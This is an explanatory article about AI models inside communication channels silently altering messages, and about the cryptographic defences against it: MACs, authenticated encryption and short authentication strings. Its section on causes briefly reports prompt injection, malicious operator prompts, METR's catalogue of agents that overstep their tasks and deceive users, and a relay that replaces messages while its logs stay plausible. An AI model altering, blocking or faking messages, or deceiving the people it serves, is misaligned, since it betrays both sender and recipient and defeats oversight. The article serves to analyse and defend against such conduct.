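# Can an AI model inside a communication channel be stopped from silently altering what passes through it?

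## What silent alteration is, and where a model can sit between two parties

Silent alteration is a change to the content of a message that neither the sender nor the recipient authorized, and that neither can notice from what they see. People have long worried that couriers and telegraph clerks might do this. The worry now extends to AI models, because people use them to translate, summarize, edit and forward messages, and some of these models run inside the network itself. T-Mobile's *America’s Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026) announced live translation of phone calls in more than 50 languages, on any phone that uses the US carrier's network. "The intelligence is built into our network, not in the phones," the company's chief technology officer, John Saw, said in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile is trying to make voice calling cool again*.

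Suppose that Alice writes to Bob: "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March, but only if the inspection passes." Somewhere on the way the message turns into one of these:

- "Pay 4,900 euros on 3 March, but only if the inspection passes."
- "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March."
- "Could you pay 4,000 euros on 3 March, ideally once the inspection has passed?"

Alice could have written any of them, so Bob has no reason to ask. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes a model that interviews the sender and then answers the recipient's questions, and it measures the model's failures as omissions, additions and inaccurate claims. The changed amount is an inaccurate claim and the dropped condition is an omission. The softened tone is harder to classify, because the amount, date and inspection are all still there, but the order now reads as a request and the condition as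 a preference.

A *channel* is everything a message passes through between the person who writes it and the person who reads it. When Alice messages Bob, the channel includes her keyboard and messaging app, the servers that carry the message, Bob's phone, and any model that summarizes his inbox. An *endpoint* is a device or program where the message is readable because someone writes, reads or decrypts it there. An *intermediary* is any party or program between sender and recipient that carries, reads or changes the message. A service that decrypts Alice's message and encrypts it again for Bob is both, because it is an endpoint of two encrypted connections and an intermediary between Alice and Bob.

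The definition depends on both authorization and visibility. If Alice asks her phone for a friendlier wording and approves the result, she authorized the change, even if Bob never learns that a model wrote the sentence. Research on AI-mediated communication covers this kind of help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual definition, in which an agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) comes closer to silent alteration with the idea of a concealed third party who shapes what passes between two people without their full awareness.

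A model can also alter content unnoticed when everyone has been told it is there. Deutsche Telekom (2026) describes a feature that summarizes a phone call inside the mobile network and sends the summary by RCS, the successor to SMS, after an audible announcement to everyone on the call. Bob, who was on the call, may remember that the payment depended on the inspection, but a colleague who reads only the summary would not notice if the model left that condition out.

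### Four properties that can fail separately

*Confidentiality* means that only the intended people can read the message. *Integrity* means that the bytes Bob receives are the bytes Alice sent. *Authenticity* means that the message comes from the sender it names. IEEE's *Message authentication* draws the same distinctions. When a model rewrites text, the channel also needs *faithfulness*, which means that a translated, summarized or edited text keeps the meaning it was supposed to keep.

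If Alice signs her message digitally and sends it over an open line, anyone can read it, but Bob can still verify every character. Encryption without a check for changes stops outsiders from reading the text, but one of them may be able to alter it without Bob noticing. If a stranger opens an account in Alice's name and sends Bob the 4,900-euro version over a well-protected connection, the bytes arrive intact and nobody else reads them, but Alice never wrote them. Authenticity without integrity is rarer, because the tools that prove origin usually prove it for particular bytes. It can occur when a service checks Alice's identity only at login and then forwards her text with no further protection.

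Faithfulness can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the model on Alice's phone shortens her message to "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March" before the phone encrypts and signs it, dropping her condition that the inspection must pass. The message still comes from her phone, Bob receives it exactly as sent, and no outsider has read it. A good translation, by contrast, can change nearly all of the text and remain faithful. "Zahle am 3. März 4.000 Euro, aber nur, wenn die Inspektion bestanden wird" has the same meaning as Alice's English message, though even the number is written differently, with a point instead of a comma.

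The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary of security terms, defines *data integrity* as the property of data that nobody has altered "in an unauthorized manner". A translation that Bob ordered would respect integrity in this sense. A program that compares bytes would report a difference for both the good translation and the false amount, because the bytes don't show what Bob ordered.

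Researchers do not agree on one test of faithfulness either. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls a summary sentence contradicting if the source logically implies its negation, and fabricated if the source neither implies nor contradicts it and general knowledge does not support it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim in the sentence. The 4,900 euros fail both tests. The dropped condition is harder to judge. The order to pay should fail the stricter rule, because Alice never gave it without the condition. But under the scoring notes in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence can omit some or even all details if it keeps the original meaning, so a grader who considers the inspection a detail would accept the short version.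 The polite version might pass even the stricter rule, which allows stylistic paraphrase and applies only to facts.

### Hashes, codes, signatures and the man-in-the-middle

A *hash* function turns a message of any length into a fixed-length value that serves as its fingerprint. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry defines the cryptographic kind as one for which nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a value chosen in advance, or two messages that produce the same value. Changing 4,000 to 4,900 in a message therefore changes its hash. But a hash sent alongside the message with no other protection does little to protect it, because whoever changes the message can compute a new hash to match.

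A *message authentication code*, or MAC, adds a secret key that Alice and Bob share. Alice computes a checksum from the key and the message, and Bob does the same and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot make a valid checksum for the 4,900-euro version, so Bob can detect deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. He cannot use the MAC to prove to a court that Alice was the author, because he holds the same key and could have made the checksum himself. This is why NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry excludes non-repudiation, the cryptographic term for such proof.

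A *digital signature* uses two keys. Alice signs with a private key that only she holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that her key signed those exact bytes. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures provide authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, but not confidentiality. A signature doesn't show how the bytes were produced. If a model drops the condition from Alice's message before her phone signs it, Bob gets a valid signature on the wrong message.

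A *man-in-the-middle* is a party that runs one connection with Alice and another with Bob while each believes they are connected directly to the other. According to NIST's *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* entry, the purpose is to intercept or alter what passes between them. Both connections may be correctly encrypted and have valid MACs, because the party in the middle holds the keys to both. Some AI researchers use the term more loosely. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) applies it to anyone who controls a component between a user and a language model, even if they intercept no network traffic.

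In *end-to-end encryption*, only the communicating endpoints hold the keys. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual path: the sender's device encrypts the message, the platform passes on the ciphertext (the scrambled form), and the recipient's device decrypts it. The paper treats confidentiality as the core guarantee and integrity as one of the extra properties that good systems add. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an internet standards draft that has since expired, was stricter. It required integrity and counted allowing a third party to manipulate the data as a violation, even where that party says the user agreed. By that standard, an outside editing service that rewrites Alice's messages breaks end-to-end encryption even if she agreed to it.

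### Where the model sits

What a model can do to the message depends mostly on its position.

| Position of the model | What it can read | What it can change | Who gave it access |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the path, without keys | Ciphertext, plus details such as sender, recipient, time and size | The ciphertext, which it can damage, replace, delay or drop | The network or platform that carries the message |
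| Relay that may decrypt | The whole message | Any part of it, before encrypting it again | Whoever routes traffic through the relay |
| At an endpoint, with the user's keys or account | Whatever the device or account hands over, up to every message | Text before encryption or after decryption; with account access, also messages in the user's name | The user, or the maker of the device or app through its default settings |
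| Translator, summarizer or editor | The text it has to work on | All of the wording, because that is its task | Alice, Bob, or a service that one of them uses |

Knodel and colleagues point out that a messaging company could feed its users' ciphertext to a model on its own servers, but without the keys the model could extract nothing meaningful from it.

Relays are in a much stronger position. *MIRROR* (2026) considers AI agents that exchange messages through third-party gateways. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the messages from one machine to the next, but the gateway is a legitimate endpoint of each connection, so it receives the plaintext and can modify it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) places an authorized relay between a coding agent and the model that directs it. The relay can replace messages while the record that a developer later inspects stays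 plausible.

End-to-end encryption does not keep plaintext from an assistant on Alice's phone, because the phone supplies it to the assistant. Knodel and colleagues observe that no technical measure could let people read their own messages and also prevent them from showing those messages to others. How much an assistant receives varies by product. According to the documentation they reviewed in early 2025, Meta AI in WhatsApp read only messages that mentioned it by name and explicit replies to those messages. Apple Intelligence could summarize long message threads. It handled some requests on the phone, sent others to a protected server run by Apple, and passed some to ChatGPT, asking the user first by default. Apple had not published the criteria for choosing among these options. Apple Intelligence had access by default to apps whose developers had built in support for it, so "the user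 gave it access" can mean only that the user did not turn it off.

Unlike the other entries in the table, translators, summarizers and editors are defined by their task, which they can do anywhere. A summarizer may run on Bob's phone. T-Mobile's translator runs inside the network, where it needs unencrypted speech, so it is also a relay. *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* (Fulde, 2026) presents another such relay, a call assistant that translates and summarizes calls without an app on anyone's phone. Relay protections are still useful in such cases, but they cannot forbid changes to the text, because the customer asked for changes.

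### Why the text changed

The most ordinary cause of silent alteration is error, where the model misreads, omits or embellishes something without anyone wanting it to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed the meaning of text even when asked only for grammar edits. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that none of nine models, at default settings, preserved a stated opinion more than 70% of the time.

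A third party may also have manipulated the model. In a *prompt injection*, someone places text in the model's input, perhaps through a web page or a shared document, and the model follows it as an instruction. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists content retrieved from the internet as one way an outsider can change a model's behavior. Alice, Bob and the company that runs the model may all be unaware of the manipulation.

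Finally, the change may serve the operator's aim or the model's own. An operator can write its aim into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any message, and *Injecting Falsehoods* lists system prompts from malicious operators among its examples. An aim of the model's own is harder to establish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR drew 18 of the cases from its own capability tests and chose those because they were interesting, so the catalogue does not measure how often a translator or a mail assistant would behave this way.

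Bob cannot tell how the sentence "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March" came about. It is what he would receive from a summarizer that treated the inspection as a minor detail, a model that obeyed a planted instruction, a model whose operator earns a fee on every payment, or Alice herself if she had changed her mind about the inspection. If Bob could see her original text, he would know that something had changed, but not why.

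A pattern across many altered messages reveals more than a single alteration, but it can also mislead. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when one model rewrote texts against gun control, about 21% of its versions came out in favor, while the opposite shift occurred in under 1% of cases. Such a tilt looks deliberate but could equally be a by-product of training.

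The system prompt, the full input (where a planted instruction would still be visible) and the logs are better evidence than the text itself. None of the agents in METR's catalogue took effective steps to erase evidence from their transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also notes that many public accounts of incidents gave too little information to grade them easily. Bob usually has even less information than those accounts provide, because the logs belong to whoever runs the model.

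## Authenticated encryption: a model on the path without the keys

A model on the path without the keys might run in a router, at a phone carrier or on a messaging company's servers, and it handles Alice's message only as ciphertext. The standard protection is authenticated encryption, which makes Bob's phone reject any ciphertext altered on the way. TLS, current Wi-Fi and the large encrypted messengers all use it. It works only if Alice and Bob share a secret key and neither has unknowingly agreed on one with a man-in-the-middle. They can check this by comparing a short authentication string. Authenticated encryption does not stop a relay that is allowed to decrypt the message from altering it.

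### How the recipient detects a change

The usual form is *authenticated encryption with associated data*, or AEAD. Alice's phone feeds four things into the cipher:

- the key *K*, a secret of 128 or 256 bits that only the two phones hold
- the nonce *N*, a "number used once", which may be public but must never repeat under the same key
- the plaintext *P*, here "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March, but only if the inspection passes."
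- the associated data *A*, such as Bob's address or the protocol version, which the network has to read but must not change

The cipher returns a ciphertext *C* and a tag *T*, which is usually 128 bits long:

Enc(*K*, *N*, *A*, *P*) = (*C*, *T*)

Bob's phone uses the key to compute what the tag should be for the nonce, associated data and ciphertext it received. If the result equals *T*, the phone decrypts the message. If even one bit differs, it returns an error, which cryptographers write as ⊥, and shows Bob no text at all:

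Dec(*K*, *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) = *P* or ⊥

The tag is needed because many ciphers, including the widely used AES-GCM, encrypt by combining each bit of the message with a bit of a secret keystream. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so a model that correctly guessed the wording could change the amount without learning the key. The tag prevents this as a MAC does, because a changed *C* needs a new *T*.

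Cryptographers call this guarantee *ciphertext integrity*, or INT-CTXT, and define it by a game. A program picks a random key. An attacker who does not know the key can have any messages encrypted and can submit ciphertexts for decryption. The attacker wins if the decryption accepts a combination of nonce, associated data, ciphertext and tag that the encryption never produced. A scheme has ciphertext integrity if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre used this game in *Authenticated Encryption* (2000) to compare three ways of combining a cipher with a MAC. Only encrypting first and then computing the MAC over the ciphertext gave ciphertext integrity for every sound choice of cipher and MAC.

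Skill with language doesn't help the attacker, because the attacker in the game already chooses the messages. A model that could predict Alice's every word still couldn't make a valid tag for "Pay 4,900 euros".

The model could still guess the tag, but a random 128-bit guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, and *q* guesses succeed with probability at most *q*/2¹²⁸. A trillion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of success. The proven bound for AES-GCM is slightly weaker because it grows with the number of 16-byte blocks in the message, but Alice's sentence fills only four. A TLS connection also ends at the first bad tag, which limits the model to one wrong guess per connection.

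Programming mistakes are a more realistic danger. If software repeats a nonce under the same AES-GCM key, an eavesdropper can learn enough to forge tags. Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the internet for this mistake and found 184 web servers that repeated nonces (*Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, 2016).

### What a model can still do without the keys

Ciphertext integrity rules out only new ciphertexts. A model on the path can still drop, delay, repeat or reorder messages, and everything Bob receives will be a ciphertext that Alice's phone made. If Bob's payment software accepted a second copy of Alice's order, he would pay 8,000 euros, because both copies would have valid tags.

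Sequence numbers expose most of this. In TLS, both sides count the records they exchange and mix the count into the nonce. If a record is repeated, missing or out of order, the receiver uses the wrong nonce and the tag check fails. Messaging apps have to be more tolerant because phones lose their connection and messages arrive late. The Signal protocol uses a fresh key for every message and deletes it after use, so a second copy can't be decrypted. It also numbers the messages so that Bob's app can detect a gap, but the app's designers decide whether Bob sees a warning.

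A *transcript check* covers a whole exchange. Each side computes a hash of everything it has sent and received, and the two sides compare hashes, using their shared key to protect the comparison. TLS does this at the end of its opening handshake, after the devices agree on a cipher. If an intermediary had deleted the stronger ciphers from Alice's list to make the devices use a weak one, the hashes would differ and the connection would fail. A messaging app can do the same for a conversation by including in each message a hash of the earlier ones.

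The end of a conversation is harder to protect. Suppose Alice writes an hour later, "The inspection failed, don't pay", and the model blocks this message and every later one. Bob's phone never receives a later message that would reveal the gap, so he pays. He can't tell a blocked message from one that Alice never wrote. If Bob's phone sends authenticated receipts, Alice will see that none has arrived, but she can't tell whether somebody blocked her message or Bob's phone is off. For anything urgent, she would have to call him if no receipt arrived.

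The model can also watch the timing and size of messages. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text of AI assistants' encrypted answers from the size of the packets. Several assistants sent their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each packet's size revealed the length of the token. Their model reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. Providers responded by padding the packets or sending several tokens together. The leak harmed only confidentiality, but a model on the path that could identify which message carried a payment order could choose to delay it.

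### Four failures and their repairs

WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, used a checksum with no secret key to detect changes to messages. The sender appended this checksum, called CRC-32 and designed to catch random transmission errors, to the message and encrypted both with a keystream. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), by Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, explained why this failed. CRC-32 is linear, so flipping particular bits of a message always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the message contains. An attacker could therefore alter an encrypted packet and correct its encrypted checksum without the key, and the receiver would accept the packet as genuine. By changing a packet's destination, an attacker could also get the Wi-Fi access point to decrypt the contents and send them there.

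Encrypting an ordinary checksum does not turn it into a MAC. The Wi-Fi industry therefore added a keyed check that existing hardware could run, as part of WPA in 2003. A year later, WPA2 introduced AES-CCMP, a form of authenticated encryption.

Even a working check is useless if software ignores the result. In *Efail*, Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018) found this problem in encrypted email. The S/MIME standard encrypted messages without any check for changes. OpenPGP had a check, but when it failed, several mail programs displayed a warning and showed the altered text anyway. An attacker who had obtained an encrypted email could alter it so that the recipient's program decrypted it and leaked the text while loading outside content such as an image. The researchers found such leaks in 25 of the 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs they tested. Signatures did not help,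 because the programs displayed the mail whether or not its signature was valid.

Software makers patched the individual leaks, but researchers soon got around some of the patches. Changes to the standards were a more durable fix. New drafts recommended AES-GCM for S/MIME and added authenticated encryption to OpenPGP, advising that users should not get access to text that failed the check. In EFAIL, missing integrity protection led to a loss of confidentiality, which is why software should return an error and no text when a tag is bad.

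In *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (2022), Martin Albrecht and colleagues examined MTProto, the protocol between Telegram's apps and its servers. They found that someone on the network could reorder the messages an app sent to the server, because the server did not enforce the order in which the user had sent them. In their example, a user sends "I say yes to", "pizza", "I say no to" and "crime". An attacker without the key can swap "pizza" and "crime" without changing a byte of any message, so that the user appears to support crime.

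Telegram changed its software in 2021 after the researchers reported this and three other weaknesses. They also proved that a slightly modified MTProto would protect confidentiality and integrity. The proof, however, relies on assumptions about its components that cryptographers had hardly studied. A protocol therefore has to authenticate each message's position as well as its content, and the receiver has to enforce that position.

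The fourth case involved a dishonest sender. Facebook Messenger let users of its encrypted chats report abusive messages. *Fast Message Franking* (2018), by Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs and colleagues, showed how a sender could evade these reports. AES-GCM does not guarantee that a ciphertext opens under only one key. A sender could therefore choose two keys and construct one ciphertext that decrypted, with a valid tag, to an abusive picture under one key and a harmless picture under the other. The recipient saw the abusive picture, but a report to Facebook contained only the harmless one. The researchers called such pictures "invisible salamanders".

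Facebook repaired its reporting system, and the paper proposed a more general remedy, *committing* encryption, which makes it infeasible to create a ciphertext that opens under two keys. A model without the keys cannot create such a ciphertext, because doing so requires knowing both keys. But the attack matters wherever people assume that everyone with the same ciphertext has read the same message, as a moderator or the members of a group chat might. A system that relies on this assumption needs committing encryption, because ciphertext integrity does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

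### Can a model break the cipher itself?

All of these protections assume that the model on the path cannot work out the key. AI models found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so the assumption needs checking. In a typical connection, *public-key* methods, mainly RSA and elliptic curves, let two devices agree on a key and prove who they are. A *symmetric* cipher such as AES then uses that key to encrypt the messages and compute the tags.

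The symmetric part has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in use. The other improved on earlier attacks against a version of AES-128 shortened from ten scrambling rounds to seven. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), Aumasson saw no threat to AES and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

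The public-key part is in more doubt. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one program cannot remove them. The companies had reported them to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government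 had disclosed whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

The two companies say the findings do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which NIST published in 2024 to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) had already declared its confidence in them on 3 December, after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST seemed to mean other research, which Anthropic had published on 30 November and which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), joked that using that research would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. To judge whether the new standards are safe from the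 secret findings, the public therefore has only the companies' word and the US government's decision to recommend the standards for its own classified systems.

Outsiders have used an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December to try to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, but still accepted RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves, which secure most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less certain. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified one of the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the advisory might well have included both even without a new attack.

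Other hints conflict. Soghoian reported that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, and can mean an attack that beats the design's promised security but is still impractical. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, in a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Bellovin took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring, the problem RSA's security relies on. No official source has settled the matter.

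If a widely used curve were broken, the tag would still work as designed, but a model that recovered the key could decrypt Alice's message, change it and compute a new valid tag. To do this unnoticed while the message was in transit, the model would have to recover the key for that connection almost immediately, or already have recovered a long-lived private key that a server or person uses to prove their identity. Such a key may stay in use for months or years, so even a slow attack on it could allow a man-in-the-middle to impersonate its owner. The NSA warns that adversaries are recording encrypted traffic now to decrypt it later, which endangers secrets but does not let anyone alter a message that Bob acted on years earlier.

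Replacing signatures and certificates is therefore especially important for preventing silent alteration. Valsorda considers post-quantum authentication an immediate task, although engineers had thought it could wait. Authentication is also harder to upgrade than key exchange, because it is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. For key exchange, many systems can already use a *hybrid*, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. The resulting key stays secret as long as either method remains unbroken. The NSA had opposed hybrids but now permits them. It also accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 where ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard, is not yet available.

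These remedies also suggest that the secret findings do not concern AES, because new ways to agree on a key would be little use if the cipher that used the key were weak.

Officials have described the threat as less urgent than some commentators have. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda observed that this wording would also fit a working attack that few organizations could afford. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but also denied any immediate threat. Even so, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their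 own switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The assumption may become harder for outside experts to test. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the government's right to decide such matters. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. People trust AES largely because researchers have published their attempts to break it for decades. Under the proposed rules, Alice and Bob might not hear of a successful attempt until long after the NSA did.

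## Short authentication strings: detecting a middleman by comparing a few characters

Authenticated encryption protects Alice's message only if she and Bob share a key that nobody else has. If they have never met, their phones must agree on that key over the channel they want to protect. A man-in-the-middle, or middleman, can interfere with this agreement, and an AI model on the servers of a phone carrier or messaging company would be well placed to do so. A *short authentication string* (SAS) can expose the interference. Each phone derives a few characters, words or pictures from the key agreement, and Alice and Bob check that they see the same ones.

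### Agreeing on a key in public

*Diffie-Hellman key agreement*, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, lets two devices compute a shared secret from messages that anyone may read. Both phones know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*, which are public. Alice's phone picks a secret number *a* and sends *A* = *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. Bob's phone picks a secret *b* and sends *B* = *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each phone then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

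*B*ᵃ mod *p* = *A*ᵇ mod *p* = *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*

In a small example, *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3. Alice's phone sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4, and Bob's sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. Alice's phone then computes 10⁴ mod 23, and Bob's computes 4³ mod 23. Both get 18, which is their shared secret. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could find the secrets by trying every exponent. With a prime of 3,072 bits, no published method can find them in a realistic time on today's computers. Elliptic-curve versions replace these powers with operations on the points of a curve.

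A middleman can attack this exchange without finding anyone's secret. Suppose it picks its own secret, 2, and sends 5² mod 23 = 2 to both phones in place of the values they sent each other. Alice's phone computes 2⁴ mod 23 = 16, and Bob's computes 2³ mod 23 = 8. The middleman can compute both numbers, so it shares one key with Alice and another with Bob and can alter whatever passes between them.

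The exchange fails because nobody can tell from the number 2 alone whose it is. Websites solve this with certificates, in which a company the browser trusts vouches for the site's key. Messaging apps usually get Bob's key from the operator's server, so Alice has to trust the operator. With a short authentication string, she needs to trust neither a certificate company nor the operator. Alice's phone holds the secret 16 and Bob's holds 8, so strings derived from them will almost always differ.

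### How ZRTP runs the check

ZRTP is a key agreement protocol for internet calls, and Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas (2011), in *ZRTP*, published its specification, RFC 6189. It needs no certificates and no trusted server. If Bob's phone starts the exchange, it runs as follows:

1. The phones tell each other which versions and algorithms they support. Each also sends a random identifier that its app generated at installation.
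2. Bob's phone chooses its secret and computes its public value, but sends only a hash of the message that will contain this value, together with Alice's greeting. This hash is the *commitment*: it hides the value but prevents Bob's phone from changing it later.
3. Alice's phone sends its public value.
4. Bob's phone reveals its public value. Alice's phone checks it against the commitment, and if they don't match, it warns her and ends the exchange.
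5. Both phones compute the Diffie-Hellman secret and derive the encryption keys and the string from it.
6. Alice and Bob read the string aloud to each other.

In step 5, the phones hash the Diffie-Hellman secret together with both identifiers, the messages exchanged so far and any secret they kept from an earlier call. They feed the result, *s*₀, into a key derivation function (KDF), which produces separate outputs for separate purposes:

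SAS = the first bits of KDF(*s*₀, "SAS")

The string doesn't have to be secret, because nobody can work backwards from it to the encryption keys. The phones also reject a public value of 1 or *p* − 1, since either would leave at most two possible secrets, which would be easy to guess.

Zimmermann and colleagues require a live human at the other end of the spoken comparison. They call a comparison with a robot voice "worse than useless and absolutely unsafe", because a middleman can easily forge the voice. The same exchange can supply a key for text chat, so Alice and Bob could compare strings on a call and then use that key for the payment order.

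Many people never compare the string, so ZRTP adds *key continuity*. After each call, the phones store a new secret and mix it into the next call's keys. A middleman who missed the first call lacks this secret, so it cannot join later without causing a mismatch. A middleman who was there from the start shares one stored secret with Alice and another with Bob, so it must intercept every later call as well. If it misses one, the phones detect that their stored secrets differ.

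A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as Bob restoring his phone from an old backup. The app must therefore warn the user and ask them to compare the strings, and it repeats the warning on every call until the user confirms that they match. Key continuity detects a middleman who misses a call, so it offers less protection against a model in a carrier's network if that network carries every call between Alice and Bob. The model could intercept all their calls until one of them used another connection.

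### Why the commitment must come first

Suppose the phones simply exchanged public values and then displayed a 16-bit string, which has 65,536 possible forms. A middleman could wait for both values, compute the strings that different choices of its own values would produce, and send nothing until it found two that matched. Because it could choose on both sides, a few hundred candidates per side would probably be enough, and a computer could try them in less than a second. Alice and Bob would see identical strings and might not notice a delay.

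A longer string alone is a poor remedy. The number of candidates the middleman needs on each side grows only with the square root of the number of possible strings, so even a 42-bit string would require about two million per side. A string long enough to make this search impractical would be too long to read aloud comfortably.

The commitment prevents the middleman from searching for values that make the two strings match. It must commit to a value before it sees Alice's, because it is posing as Bob, and it must send Bob a value while his is still hidden by his commitment, because it is posing as Alice. Whichever side it finishes first, it has to fix its value for the other side before it can compute that side's string, so the two strings match only by luck. The middleman cannot try again within the same exchange, because a different value would not fit the commitment, and extra computing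 power does not help.

In 2005 Vaudenay, in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, proved a precise limit for a protocol of this kind. Alice sends her message with a commitment to a random *k*-bit number *R*ₐ. Bob answers with his own random number *R*ᵦ, and Alice opens her commitment. The string is *R*ₐ ⊕ *R*ᵦ, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For a single attempt, the attacker's chance of getting Bob to accept a false message is

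*P* ≤ 2⁻ᵏ + ε

Here ε is the small advantage an attacker might gain from weaknesses in the commitment scheme. The bound holds unless the attacker has enough computing time to break that scheme.

The proof considers the order in which the attacker deals with Alice and Bob. If the attacker finishes with Alice first, Bob chooses *R*ᵦ only after the attacker has fixed everything else. If the attacker starts with Bob, it must answer Alice while *R*ₐ is still hidden. Either way, the attacker must fix its own values without knowing a random number that affects the comparison. The bound can hardly be improved, because an attacker who guesses succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

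### How long the string has to be

*Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (Schürmann, Kabus and colleagues, 2017) describes the two common ZRTP formats. One shows two words from the PGP word list, such as "spearhead Yucatan", and the other four characters, such as "bz4f". Matrix, an open standard for encrypted chat, uses seven emoji from a set of 64, with repeats allowed.

| String | Possible strings | Chance that one attempt produces a match | Attempts for a 50% chance of at least one match |
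|---|---|---|---|
| Two PGP words (16 bits) | 256² = 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | about 45,000 |
| Four base-32 characters (20 bits) | 32⁴ = 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 727,000 |
| Seven Matrix emoji (42 bits) | 64⁷ = 4,398,046,511,104 | 1 in 4.4 trillion | about 3 trillion |

These odds assume that the software works correctly and that people compare the whole string. A model that attacked a million calls protected by two words would get about 15 matches by chance. The other pairs of callers would see different words, so the attack would soon be discovered if even a few of them checked. A chance match is far less likely with the emoji. In a 2019 blog post (uhoreg.ca), a Matrix developer calculated that if one person verified keys with all 7.7 billion people then alive, and a middleman attacked every attempt, there would still be a 99.8% chance that every attack would fail.

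Vaudenay showed that repeated attempts can be more dangerous if people exchange strings by postcard or voicemail. An attacker can delay or replay these messages to try the string from any of Alice's sessions in any of Bob's. If Alice runs *Q*ₐ sessions and Bob runs *Q*ᵦ, the chance of success against a *k*-bit string can rise to about *Q*ₐ × *Q*ᵦ × 2⁻ᵏ. With three sessions each and a 15-bit string, that chance is about 9 in 32,768, which is about as safe as a four-digit bank PIN with three tries.

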